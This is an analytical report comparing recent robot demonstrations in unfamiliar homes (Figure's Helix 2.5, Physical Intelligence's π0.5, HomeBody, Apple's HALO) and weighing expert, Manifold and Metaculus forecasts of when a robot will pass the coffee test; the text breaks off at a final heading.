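The table scores the robots on the seven-point checklist for judging a demonstration. "Not reported" means that the maker didn't give enough information to judge the point, so a robot might deserve a better score than it gets. Fuller reporting could raise Memo's score the most, because Memo can move around and its training data comes from many homes. Physical Intelligence's robot fails several points because the company reported the most, so it would be unfair to conclude that Memo is the better coffee-maker.

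| Requirement | Figure 01 | Edinburgh arm | Memo | π∗0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home and objects absent from training | Not reported | No: the team designed the setting and described key objects to the system | Not reported | No: the robot practised with the same equipment |
| No map or scan supplied | Not reported | Not needed: worked from one spot | Not reported for espresso | Not needed: arms fixed in place |
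| Found the supplies | No: cup and water already in the machine | Partly: found a mug in a drawer | Not reported | No: equipment within reach of the arms |
| Coffee maker new to the robot | Not reported | No: used a kettle that the team had described to it | Not reported | No: 843 practice attempts |
| No human intervention | No: a person removed the cup | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported for the final tests |
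| Whole task, from the front door to the cup, in one trial | No: operated the machine only | No: began in the kitchen | No: began at the counter | No: began at the machine |
| Independent report of every trial | No: company video | No: the team's own journal paper | No: press description of a demonstration | No: the company's own tests and recordings |

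## How well do robots work in homes they have never seen?

Robots can now do a few chores in homes they have never seen, but they still fail often. In September 2026 Figure reported that its humanoid had succeeded in 56% of its attempts at chores in 30 unfamiliar homes. The chores were picking up toys, folding towels and making beds, none of which involves an appliance or a hot drink.

Physical Intelligence tested wheeled robots in three unfamiliar homes in 2025. A team from Stanford and Caltech let a humanoid explore a kitchen that was new to it, and Apple tested a humanoid in six places without a prior map. Apple's 91% success rate isn't directly comparable to Figure's 56%, because Apple counted single movements, such as sitting down, while Figure counted whole chores.

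### A hundred homes for training, three for testing

Physical Intelligence published *π0.5* in April 2025, seven months before its espresso robot. The paper describes a vision-language-action model of the same name that controls two arms on a wheeled base. To train it, the company recorded about 400 hours of such robots doing chores in about 100 homes. It added recordings from lighter arms fixed in place in many homes, laboratory recordings from several kinds of robot, and pictures and text from the web. The laboratory recordings included grinding coffee beans, which the team gave as an example of a task irrelevant to its tests.

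The model works in two stages. Given a command such as "place the dishes in the sink", it first produces a smaller instruction, such as "pick up the cup", and then produces the movements for that instruction. In symbols:

p(a, s | o, c) = p(s | o, c) × p(a | o, s)

Here *c* is the command, *o* is the camera images and the robot's joint positions, *s* is the smaller instruction, and *a* is the next stretch of movement. The last term contains *s* but not *c*, so the arms follow only the smaller instruction. If the model generates "pick up the cup" when the cup is already in the sink, the arms will try to take it back out.

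The team tested how much the choice of next step matters by having others, including GPT-4 and a human expert, make it while π0.5 still controlled the arms. GPT-4 did worst of the methods tested, even with a description of the task and a list of common instructions to choose from. The full model, which chose its own steps, did slightly better than the human expert. Holson calls ordering the steps the easy part. That is surely true of writing a recipe, but choosing the next step for a particular robot, given where its arms are now, seems to require training on robot data.

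For the final test, the company took its robots to three homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put items in a drawer, dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket, and many of these chores took two to five minutes. The team averaged the results of ten trials for each chore in each home and reported that the robots succeeded consistently.

"Succeeded" can mislead here, because the score was roughly the share of steps completed. Putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. A robot that always left one of four dishes on the worktop would average 75% without ever completing the task. A robot that completed eleven of the twelve coffee steps and then dropped the cup on the way to the householder would score 92% on a similar scale.

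Physical Intelligence also measured how many homes a robot needs to train in. It trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in their training data. Each version trained on the same number of different examples, so any improvement came from the variety of places rather than extra data. Average scores generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a comparison model trained in the test rooms.

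This is encouraging for the coffee test because it suggests that training in about a hundred homes can remove most of the disadvantage of working in an unfamiliar one, at least for tidying. It doesn't show that the robot was reliable, since a robot can also fail in rooms it knows. The result also depended on the other training data, without which the model did much worse, even when it had trained in the test rooms.

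The other data mattered most when a robot had to pick a named object off a kitchen counter. Physical Intelligence reports that with familiar types of object, the full model chose the right object 86% of the time and put it in the right place 83% of the time. Without the recordings from fixed arms in other homes, these figures fell to 66% and 57%. With unfamiliar types, removing those recordings cut the share of correct choices from 94% to 33%. The full model did better with unfamiliar types than with familiar ones, which is odd and may be chance. The drop to 33% is too large to dismiss as chance, and it matters for the coffee test because people keep coffee in many kinds of tins and jars.

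Some of the remaining failures would cause problems in a stranger's kitchen. The robots persistently struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard to open. Sometimes a robot opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away. The team also thought a longer memory would help with tasks that involve moving between rooms or remembering where things are kept, and making coffee in an unfamiliar house involves both.

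### Thirty rented homes

Figure introduced Helix 2.5, a new neural network for its humanoid, on 17 September 2026. Adcock (2026) wrote that the company had "rented 30 homes in the Bay Area", and he posted four hours of video of the robot working in them. The results are the company's own, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they had not been independently peer reviewed.

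The rules were strict. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure fixed them before the trials began:

| Chore | What the robot had to achieve | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Fold towels | Four corners of each towel within an inch of each other | 3 minutes per towel |
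| Make the bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, with the duvet smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

Figure gave no partial credit, and an attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety. A robot that put 13 of 14 toys in the basket would have failed, although π0.5's scoring would have given it about 93%. If Figure's robot succeeded at tidying living rooms 56% of the time, its overall success rate, and each toy was an independent attempt, it handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time. That is close to the 95% per step in the twelve-step coffee example.

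To keep the homes and objects unfamiliar, Figure collected the fine-tuning data for each chore outside the test homes. None of the toys, towels or bedding used in the tests appeared in that data. An AI model checked for them, and people then reviewed its findings. Figure made no adjustments between homes.

The robot used the sofas, beds and folding surfaces already in each home. The smaller objects seem to have been Figure's own, since the company had set them aside before the experiment. In a coffee test, the mug, the coffee and the machine would all belong to the householder. Figure also chose the homes, which were rented and so probably tidier than most.

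The 56% and 9% success rates come from blind tests of two versions of the model. Both had the same design and the same fine-tuning data for the chores. The version that scored 56% had first trained on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people's everyday behaviour, while the version that scored 9% had started from random values. The 9% therefore shows how little the fine-tuning data could achieve alone, not how well an earlier Figure robot performed.

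Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, bases the higher figure on 237 successes in 420 attempts. It puts the other version at 8.3%, which would be 35 successes in 420. It is unclear why other accounts give 9%, but the difference is too small to matter.

The uncertainty in the 56% itself is larger. If all 420 attempts were independent, the 95% lower bound would be about 52%. But Figure averaged 14 attempts per home, and attempts in the same home share its lighting, floor and furniture. In the extreme case where every attempt in a home ended the same way, the 420 attempts would count as only 30 independent ones, and the bound would be about 40%. The 56% also combines all three chores, so the robot may be good at one and poor at another.

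People record themselves for Index with a smartphone app and wearable cameras. According to Леви, more than 86,000 people take part each week, adding about 35 minutes of video every second. That is roughly four hours a week per person, or about 50,000 hours a day in total, compared with the 400 hours that Physical Intelligence recorded on its mobile robots.

Figure emphasises that none of the test chores makes up more than 1.90% of Index. But 1.90% of a single day's video would be about 960 hours, so the model may have learned from a great deal of bed-making. That is not a fault, since people also need practice to get good at it. Because Index records everyday behaviour, it presumably includes a lot of coffee-making too, which could ease the shortage of data that has held robots back, although video doesn't record how hard a hand is gripping.

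Figure also claims it can predict how much more data will help. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index, with the largest amount eight times the smallest, and used those trained on less data to forecast how much error the one trained on the most would make in predicting recorded movements. Infobae reports that the forecast was correct to four decimal places. This is impressive, but Figure has not shown how far that error must fall before the robot makes nine beds out of ten.

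Unfamiliar surroundings may no longer be the main reason the robot fails, and many of its failures might also happen in a familiar home. The company's previous model, Helix 02, learned each task from data collected in the same place where it would work. Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate on one task in homes it had never seen, with half as much fine-tuning data. This is weak evidence, because the two models differ in other ways and Helix 2.5 might do better still with data from the test homes.

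### A kitchen that the robot explores first

None of the chores in Figure's trial required the robot to find out where a household keeps things. HomeBody, the system from Stanford and Caltech, attempts this. It explores a kitchen and makes a digital copy of it before starting work. In September 2026, the team used GPT-6 Astra to direct a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot. Astra could consult the digital copy and use five skills to move the robot's body.

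The skills spare the language model from working out how to move each joint. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence? (2026)* describes a test on the same type of humanoid without these skills. Astra had to specify angles for 14 arm joints, and could only open or close each hand as a whole. The researchers locked the robot's legs and waist while it handled objects on a table. They kept three runs, and the two successful ones each took more than an hour. In separate walking runs, each command could move the robot forward at most 22.5 cm, so crossing a five-metre room would take at least 23 commands.

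An hour is far over Manifold's 20-minute limit. HomeBody's approach should be faster, because one call to a skill can replace a long series of joint commands, but it is still slow enough in places that the researchers sped up their video.

The team's two tasks in one laboratory kitchen show that a robot can explore a room and then use what it found, but not how often the method works or whether it would work in a crowded family kitchen. Although the room was new to the robot, the researchers knew it and could have designed the five skills with its drawers and worktops in mind. Trying the same system in thirty rented homes would be a much better test.

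### What Apple's 91% measures

Apple's system, HALO, never trained in a real home. For *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation*, Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 furnished virtual rooms and about 300 hours of a humanoid moving through them. This took 48 hours on 250 powerful graphics processors. To record as much motion by teleoperation, people would have had to control a robot remotely for at least 300 hours.

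Three layers of software control the robot, which is a Unitree G1 like HomeBody's:

1. A vision-language model looks at the camera image about every two seconds. It splits a request into steps, such as crouching under a table and then sitting on a chair, and decides when each is finished.
2. A second network plans the next five seconds of movement for the whole body, and makes a new plan about three times a second.
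3. A third network adjusts the joints 50 times a second to follow the plan and keep the robot balanced. It uses a depth camera, so it can respond when the chair is slightly lower than the plan assumed.

The team tested each of six skills ten times in each of six real places, for a total of 360 trials. The 91% is the average over the six skills.

| Skill | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
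| Walk to an object | Stopping within 1 metre of it | 92% |
| Sit | Ending up seated at the chair | 85% |
| Go through a door | Sidestepping through a half-open door without hitting it | 93% |
| Crouch | Passing under a table without hitting it | 100% |
| Crawl | The same, under a lower table | 90% |
| Push a box | Moving it at least 30 cm | 88% |

None of these skills involves picking anything up, and the robot doesn't open the door, which is already ajar. Stopping within a metre of a named object helps a robot reach a coffee machine, but the simulated kitchen tests required a robot to place a mug within 4 cm of the right spot. The virtual rooms were mostly living rooms, offices and bedrooms, not kitchens, and the robot learned to walk to only five kinds of object: an armchair, a basketball, a box, a person and a rubbish bin.

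The tests that combined skills are closer to the coffee test. Hu and colleagues tried three sequences ten times each in one real place, and the robot succeeded in 70% of the trials. It went through the door and walked to an object in all ten trials, and it crouched and then sat down in six of ten. It completed the longest sequence, which was to crouch, walk to a box and push it, in five of ten.

In three of the five failures on the longest sequence, the robot came out of its crouch with its head turned away from the box and went after other things instead of looking around for the box. The team suggests adding simple searching behaviour, such as turning on the spot. A robot would need this kind of behaviour to find a kitchen.

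In the simulated trials, the robot got through the door 91% of the time and walked to an object 98% of the time when the team tested these skills separately. If the two were independent, it would have done both 0.91 × 0.98 = 89% of the time, but it did both only 71% of the time. Its position after going through the door made it harder to walk to the object. For the same reason, the 54% estimate for the twelve coffee steps could be too high if a robot's builders have tested the steps only one at a time.

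Training in a wider variety of virtual rooms helped at first and then made little difference. In simulated tests of sitting down, the success rate was 43% after training in one room, 64% after ten, 81% after 100 and 84% after 1,000. In the simulated kitchens, too, most of the gain came from the first few dozen. One explanation is that a hundred rooms are enough and the remaining failures have other causes. Another is that a program furnishes all the rooms from the same stock of parts, so the thousandth virtual room differs less from the earlier ones than a thousandth real home would.

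### Epoch AI's assessment, and what has changed

Epoch AI reviewed the state of autonomous robots in February 2026, after π0.5 but before the other three results. The review, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), sorted tasks into five categories: early research stage, significant limits in lab, validated in lab, pilot deployment and production deployment. None of the household chores it assessed had reached pilot or production deployment.

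| Chore | Category in February 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Commercial use beyond simple items such as towels |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Success at the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | One robot able to do the dishes, the storing and the wiping |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Careful pouring, and any test on new plants |
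| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | Closing the bag, and lifting it out of an indoor bin |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Any complete recipe for pasta or salad |

Rivière and Denain found that developers rarely demonstrate transfer, and advised readers not to assume it unless somebody has shown it. Their laundry examples suggest why. A robot from the company Dyna folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate, but napkins are all much alike. Figure's 56% isn't directly comparable, because it covers other chores as well as towels and uses different rules, but a robot that does one uniform job all day clearly has an easier task.

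Later results have made some of these judgements out of date. In February, Figure had shown its humanoid tidying a sofa area, but Epoch's reviewers saw no indication that it could do so anywhere else. It has since tidied living rooms in homes it had never seen. There is also new evidence on bed-making in unseen homes, from more homes than Physical Intelligence used and with stricter scoring. The reviewers called transfer to new buildings "largely untested" for robots that carry people around hospitals and hotels. HALO now provides a little evidence on walking in new buildings, but without a passenger.

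The ranking of the chores has not changed, because laundry and tidying were already ahead and Figure's results are for those two. None of the newer trials includes cooking a meal or cleaning a whole kitchen. It would also be premature to move laundry and tidying to "pilot deployment", because a company testing its robot in rented homes is not yet doing chores for residents. Rivière and Denain thought that a robot that could do laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000, but Figure's robot is far below 90%.

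The reviewers wrote that robots had shown only limited use of kitchen appliances other than dishwashers, for instance closing a microwave. That was a little harsh at the time, because Physical Intelligence's robot had been grinding beans and locking portafilters into an espresso machine since the previous November. But the robot had practised on that same machine, so the reviewers' broader point, that adapting to new appliance controls was an open problem, still applied.

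The label "early research stage" applies to cooking, which is much more demanding than making coffee. To pass the cooking test, a robot would have to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Making coffee also involves heat and depends on timing, so it is probably easier than cooking a meal but harder than loading a dishwasher.

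### From beds and towels to coffee

Tidying and making coffee require many of the same skills. A robot that clears toys from a living room it has never seen has to get round the furniture, recognise objects it has never handled, pick them up and put them where they belong. It also has to keep working for many minutes and detect when something has gone wrong. Helix 2.5 sometimes stepped back to get a better position, or walked round the whole bed to fix a badly placed fold. A robot making coffee would need to make similar corrections if the cup were in the wrong place.

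Putting away 14 toys takes roughly the same movement 14 times, while the twelve steps of making coffee are nearly all different. A robot that can put a ball in a basket has learned little about fitting a paper filter. This is a reason to expect making coffee to take more training than tidying, even though the number of steps is similar.

Appliance controls are the most obvious gap. Making a bed involves no controls, and a robot can see from the shape of the duvet whether it has finished. A coffee machine may not respond when the robot presses its button because the tank is empty, the lid is slightly open or the machine is still heating up, and these can look the same from outside. Rivière and Denain suspected that moving to a new place might be easier for a robot than dealing with familiar things in an unfamiliar state, such as a dishwasher that is nearly full. In the coffee test, the equivalent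 might be a filter basket that still holds used grounds.

The robots also did not have to handle hot liquid. The closest household chore in Epoch's review is watering plants. A Unitree G1 poured rather randomly, sometimes onto the leaves, and spilled water on the floor. Spilling like this from a hot kettle would be dangerous. The Edinburgh arm poured much more accurately by weighing the kettle as it emptied, but its makers had set up the kitchen themselves.

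The toys in Figure's trial lay scattered about the room, and the dishes π0.5 had to put away were already out. Coffee is usually in a closed cupboard, so the robot has to search for it. HomeBody's exploration is the best preparation for that search. HALO's failures show how far a robot can be from managing it, since that robot lost a box just by facing the wrong way.

Multiplying the best figures from different robots does not reliably estimate how often one robot could make coffee in a strange home. HALO walks to a named object 92% of the time and Physical Intelligence's arms make espresso about 90% of the time, but HALO's robot has not learned to grasp anything, and the espresso arms had 843 practice attempts at their own machine. The resulting 83% also leaves out finding the supplies and learning to use an unfamiliar machine. Nobody has measured a success rate for either in a stranger's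 kitchen.

Mistakes are also harder to undo when making coffee. A robot that drops a toy can pick it up, and one that folds a towel badly can shake it out and start again. Figure's robot failed 44% of the time even though mistakes in its chores could be undone like this. A robot that pours water into the wrong part of a coffee machine often can't undo the mistake, and the twelve-step example showed how much retrying helps. At the same level of skill, a robot should therefore do worse at making coffee than at making beds.

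## When do forecasters expect a robot to pass?

Forecasters disagree by at least five years about when a robot will pass the coffee test. In May 2026, bettors on Manifold gave a robot a 73% chance of passing before 2029, though only 22 people had bet, using play money. Two months later, Gunz quoted an unnamed survey in which the experts' median date was 2034. The two groups were also forecasting different tests, since the experts' robot has to make coffee in three unfamiliar places without a mistake, while Manifold's has to do it in one home.

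### The experts' date of 2034

Gunz gave the 2034 date in a short commentary for investors. He did not say who the experts were, how many answered, or how far apart their answers were, so the source of the figure is unconfirmed. He also gave no separate figures for the general public or for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions.

The most likely source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveyed its members about robotics at about the right time. The panel's eighth wave of questions ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, lists the subjects of recent waves as robotics, the economic effects of AI, security and geopolitics, and AI research and development. The wave on AI research and development was the fourth, in late 2025. If the list runs from newest to oldest, the robotics wave was the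 seventh, and its results would have been a few months old when Gunz wrote. The panel also often forecasts the year in which something will first happen. But this evidence is circumstantial, and another survey could have asked the same question.

If the date does come from the panel, it probably reflects the views of people who know a lot about AI but don't build robots. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts. Some are economists, who may be good at judging how fast an industry moves but have no special knowledge of how hard it is for a robot to fit a filter basket.

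The median also does not show how unsure the experts are. Across all the panel's questions, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. As an invented example, suppose a typical expert's own uncertainty about the coffee test has a standard deviation of 4 years, and the experts' central dates also have a standard deviation of 4 years. Variances add, so the combined forecast has a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 years. If that forecast is bell-shaped and centred on 2034, there is roughly a one-in-six chance of a pass before about 2028 and the same chance of none until about 2040. A pass in 2028 would therefore not necessarily prove the experts wrong.

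The panel's forecast for AGI has a much wider spread. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The institute's definition requires software to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so software could meet it without being able to make coffee. If the 2034 date comes from the same panel, its experts expect a robot to make coffee in unfamiliar kitchens about 16 years before they expect AGI, which suggests they don't regard a pass as proof of general intelligence.

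### Have the experts been too cautious?

The panel's experts have underestimated progress in software. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best AI system to score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The jump is smaller than it sounds because, as a comment under the post pointed out, the benchmark had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

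Something similar happened in the eighth wave. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take humans up to 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

These errors are a weak reason to expect a pass somewhat earlier than 2034. A laboratory can run a programming benchmark thousands of times overnight, while a robotics company has to take its robot to one house after another. Forecasts about physical machines have often been too optimistic, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks found when he reviewed his own.

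A question's design can also change the median date even when people agree about the technology. In another wave, the panel forecast when an AI system would beat a superforecaster score on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster answered 2028, earlier than the experts (2030) and the public (2033). But according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), many who gave an early date thought that beating the score wouldn't mean much, partly because developers test several systems every two weeks, so "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." This argument is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in it because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

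An expert who imagines many attempts at the coffee test should give an earlier date than one who imagines a single official trial, even if both expect robots to improve at the same speed. A robot with a 95% chance of completing each of the twelve steps has a 16% chance of making coffee in three homes in a row. If ten companies each try once with a robot that good, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%.

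The panel has also considered a slow-progress scenario for 2030 that includes coffee-making robots, but its answers don't show when it expects a robot to pass the test. The scenario text in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* also includes AI-written songs, holiday bookings and self-driving cars, so someone who thinks the scenario unlikely may be objecting to any part of it.

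### What the Manifold bettors expect

On Manifold, people bet on yes-or-no questions. A bet on yes raises the estimated probability of a yes, and a bet on no lowers it. The site has had at least three such questions about the coffee test, with different deadlines.

| Deadline for a pass | Chance of a yes | Date of the price | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 92% | 9 January 2025 | 8 |
| Before 2030 | 80% | 9 April 2025 | 14 |
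| Before 2029 | 56% | 2 November 2025 | 18 |
| Before 2029 | 73% | 9 May 2026 | 22 |

The 73% predates Figure's trial in 30 rented homes in September 2026, so it does not reflect any effect the trial had on forecasts.

Even a random poll of 22 people would have a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points either way. People who choose to bet on a robot question are not a random sample, and they are probably more enthusiastic about robots than most people. Larger bets also move the price more, so it doesn't weight all traders' opinions equally.

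Traders had bet a total of 1,377 units of Manifold's play currency on the before-2029 question by November and about 1,800 by May. The forecast rose 17 points over that period on only about 420 units of new bets, so one confident person could have caused most of the rise. Some of those bets probably came from the four new traders.

A trader who thinks the price is wrong also has little reason to correct it, because the profit is in play money and bets that settle sooner can be more fun. At 73%, a bet that pays 100 units if no robot passes before 2029 costs about 27. Someone who believes the true chance of a pass is 60% expects to get back 40 units, a gain of 48%. But she may have to wait more than two and a half years for it, which makes the gain about 16% a year.

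The prices still have some value, because a trader who follows robotics closely can add information that a general survey misses. But they are better evidence that some interested people expect a pass soon than that the chance is 73% rather than, say, 50%.

### Do the prices agree with each other?

Manifold's *In what year will a robot be created* covers the same test but lets traders bet on ranges of years. On 5 July 2025, the market had 23 traders and prices of 38% for 2025 to 2027, 33% for 2028 to 2030, 12% for 2031 to 2033 and 8% for 2034 to 2036, with the rest on later years. These prices imply a probability for each deadline in the yes-or-no questions.

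Some deadlines fall in the middle of a range, so the range's probability has to be divided among its years. If the 33% for 2028 to 2030 is spread evenly, each year gets 11 percentage points, and the chance of a pass before 2030 is 38 + 11 + 11 = 60%.

| Deadline for a pass | Implied by the year question in July 2025 | Price of the separate question | Date of the separate price |
|---|---|---|---|
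| Before 2029 | 49% | 56% | November 2025 |
| Before 2030 | 60% | 80% | April 2025 |
| Before 2035 | 86% | 92% | January 2025 |

The gaps for 2029 and 2035 are small enough to ignore, given the different dates and the small number of traders. The 20-point gap for 2030 is harder to explain. Even if traders assigned the whole 33% to 2028 and 2029, leaving no chance of a pass in 2030, the year question would imply only 71%.

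Manifold recorded the 80% price three months before the year-question prices, so traders could have become more pessimistic in between. But if both sets of prices had been available at the same time, a trader could have made a guaranteed profit by paying 20 units to bet that no robot would pass before 2030 and 71 units to bet on the two ranges that run from 2025 to 2030. The bets would have cost 91 units in total. The ranges would have paid 100 if a robot passed before 2030, the first bet would have paid 100 if none passed until after 2030, and both would have paid if a robot first passed in 2030. Traders in a busy market quickly remove such opportunities, but they may go unnoticed in a market with 14 traders.

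The year question also displayed a single date, 6 July 2030. This seems to be an average, because weighting the middle of each range by its price also gives a date in July 2030. The median, which is the fairer comparison with the experts' 2034, falls in early 2029. The average is later because even the small amounts bet on the 2040s shift it a lot.

### Why humans got only 76%

Manifold's joke question about whether a *human* will pass the coffee test by 2040 has a probability of 76%. The missing 24 points must come from the documentation rules, doubts about how the question's author will settle it, or people betting for fun, since they can't reflect doubt about human ability.

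A question about a robot depends on documentation in the same way. The chance that it resolves as yes is

P(yes) = P(able) × P(documented, if able)

where "able" means that a capable robot exists before the deadline. Suppose documentation were as unlikely for a robot as the joke price suggests for a human. The May price of 73% would then imply that the chance of a capable robot before 2029 was 0.73 ÷ 0.76, or 96%. Hardly anyone in robotics would defend that figure.

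Documentation is probably a much smaller obstacle for robots, because a company whose robot passes will want to publicize it and news sites will cover it. The market price for a robot passing should still be a little below the chance that a capable robot exists, because its makers might never try it in a stranger's home.

### Robots that cook, clean or cost less than $20,000

Metaculus collects probabilities from its users instead of bets. Three of its questions describe robots with some of the same abilities:

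| What the robot must be | Forecast | Date of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, before 2030 | 26% | July 2025 |
| A reliable, general household robot | August 2032 | October 2025 |
| On sale for less than $20,000 and able to learn new tasks from video, before 2030 | 74% | July 2026 |

The cooking question is closest to the coffee test, because "arbitrary" also excludes a kitchen that the robot has rehearsed in. But cooking requires a much wider range of skills, since a cook has to prepare different ingredients and judge when each is done. A robot that could cook in any kitchen could almost certainly make coffee there, so a coffee-making robot should be at least as likely by the same date. The forecasts fit this, since in July 2025 the cooking forecast was 26% and Manifold's year question implied about 60% for coffee. The 34-point gap could come entirely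 from the difference between the two tasks, even if forecasters agree on how fast robots will improve.

The Metaculus forecast for a general household robot, August 2032, is harder to reconcile with the experts' date of 2034 for the coffee test. The household robot has to do many chores reliably, and Manifold's question about a similar robot allows it to fail no more than 5% of the time. A robot that made coffee that reliably would have an 86% chance of succeeding in three homes in a row. The household robot should therefore arrive later than one that can pass the experts' coffee test, or at about the same time.

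The harder task has the earlier date, which suggests that Metaculus users expect robots to improve faster than the surveyed experts do. This is one of the few real differences of opinion among the forecasts. Wording might explain some of the gap, if the experts took "without making any mistakes" to rule out even dropping a spoon.

The 74% in the last row came from 112 forecasters, five times as many as had bet on the coffee test's before-2029 question. But Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* is mainly about price and method of learning. The page's reasons for a high probability include mass production in China and the many robots, including humanoids, that already cost less than $20,000. A robot could meet the question's criteria and still fail in an unfamiliar kitchen, perhaps because it learns each new task slowly from a video of that particular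 room. A laboratory could also pass the coffee test with a robot that costs a million dollars. The 74% therefore gives some support to optimism about robots in general, but is weak evidence about when one will pass the coffee test.

### The case for an earlier date

Holson thought robots were far from being able to do the household challenges in his Humanoid Olympics, but within months he had seen robots do them. He is a roboticist, so his surprise probably didn't come from misunderstanding the difficulties. He also set the tasks in advance, which makes them better evidence than a company's demonstration of something its robot already does well.

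More demonstrations were enough for robots to complete even some of the challenges that Holson had thought would need a sense of touch. If the remaining steps of making coffee are similar, companies may be able to train robots to do them without waiting for better hands.

Epoch AI found another sign of this in its February 2026 review. Every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a broadly trained model. Largely because of this, Epoch thinks robotics may be reaching the point language research reached in the last decade, when researchers discovered that a broadly trained model, after some fine-tuning, could beat one built for a single task. If this continues, robots should need less new data for each chore, and progress on towels and beds could speed up progress on coffee.

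A company attempting one of Holson's challenges can gather demonstrations of the task before filming, but the coffee test takes place in a kitchen the company has never seen, so it can't gather demonstrations there. The challenges are therefore better evidence about when robots will have the dexterity to make coffee than about when they will cope with an unfamiliar kitchen. The story also reflects some selection bias, because a magazine is more likely to write about a challenge that robots beat quickly than about one that nobody has met.

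Some industry leaders expect much faster progress than the Manifold bettors do. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was asked in January 2026 when robots would reach human-level abilities and replied "this year", according to Antena 3's *Roboți cu abilități similare oamenilor vor apărea anul acesta, spune CEO-ul Nvidia*. Nvidia sells technology to robot makers, so optimism is good for its business. Huang didn't specify which abilities he meant, but they would naturally include household chores. In September 2026, Figure's robot was still failing 44% of its attempts at chores involving toys, towels and beds.

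### The case for a later date

Brooks has a longer public record than most people who forecast robots. In 2018, he published dated predictions about robots, self-driving cars and space travel, and promised to review them every year for 32 years, until he is 95. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026), he sorted the predictions into three categories: "by" a certain date, "no earlier than" a certain date, and "not in my lifetime".

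He predicted that it would be 2028 at the earliest before a robot could physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. In his review of 1 January 2026, he wrote that "no general purpose solution is in sight". He had predicted a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048, and he still thinks people underestimate how hard this is. His last category includes a robot that understands humans as a six-year-old does.

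None of these is a forecast of the coffee test. "No earlier than 2028" sets only a lower limit, which would still be correct if the robot arrived in 2060. Lifting a frail person out of bed is also more dangerous than making coffee, so Brooks could consistently expect a robot to pass the coffee test first. The dog is a looser comparison, because the coffee test presumably doesn't require a robot to be faithful.

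Brooks's record is useful mainly for showing which way he errs. He concluded that his predictions had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic". For instance, he had said that a permanent settlement on Mars would come no earlier than 2036, and he has now moved that date to 2050. So even a sceptic expected some advances too early. His scoring favours sceptics, though, because only an early arrival can prove a "no earlier than" prediction wrong.

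Brooks also argues more generally against hype, complaining on his website that people confuse continuing research with claims that it will change everything. He recalls expert systems, the programs that were supposed to capture specialists' knowledge and let companies lay off their workers, and later enthusiasms such as IBM's Watson and nanotechnology. This history is a good reason to doubt that millions of homes will soon have a robot, but a weaker reason to doubt that a robot will pass the coffee test, because a pass requires only one that works. Brooks himself says that turning an idea into reality is hard and that deploying it at scale is harder still.

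The same distinction applies to a forecast that Robert Playter made in January 2026, when he was chief executive of Boston Dynamics. He expected robots in factories between 2028 and 2030, and thought it would probably take another five years before they were truly accessible in homes. That gives a range of 2033 to 2035, which includes the experts' date, but Playter was forecasting when households could get robots. Antena 3 describes a consensus that the home is still too chaotic and dangerous for robots, and that consumers are too sensitive to price. A laboratory trying to pass the coffee test could ignore the price, so its robot might pass years before anyone can buy it.

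Poor dexterity is a more direct reason to expect a late pass. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* that robots have become very good at walking and acrobatics, and can run a half marathon faster than a person, but he doesn't think they are even close to humans in the use of their hands. At a conference in China, he debated whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. The vast majority of the thousands of people attending voted no before the debate, and even more voted no after it. Replacing most workers is far harder than making coffee, so the vote doesn't indicate when a robot will pass, but it does show that people who build robots are not generally as optimistic as Huang.

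### How much of the disagreement is about wording?

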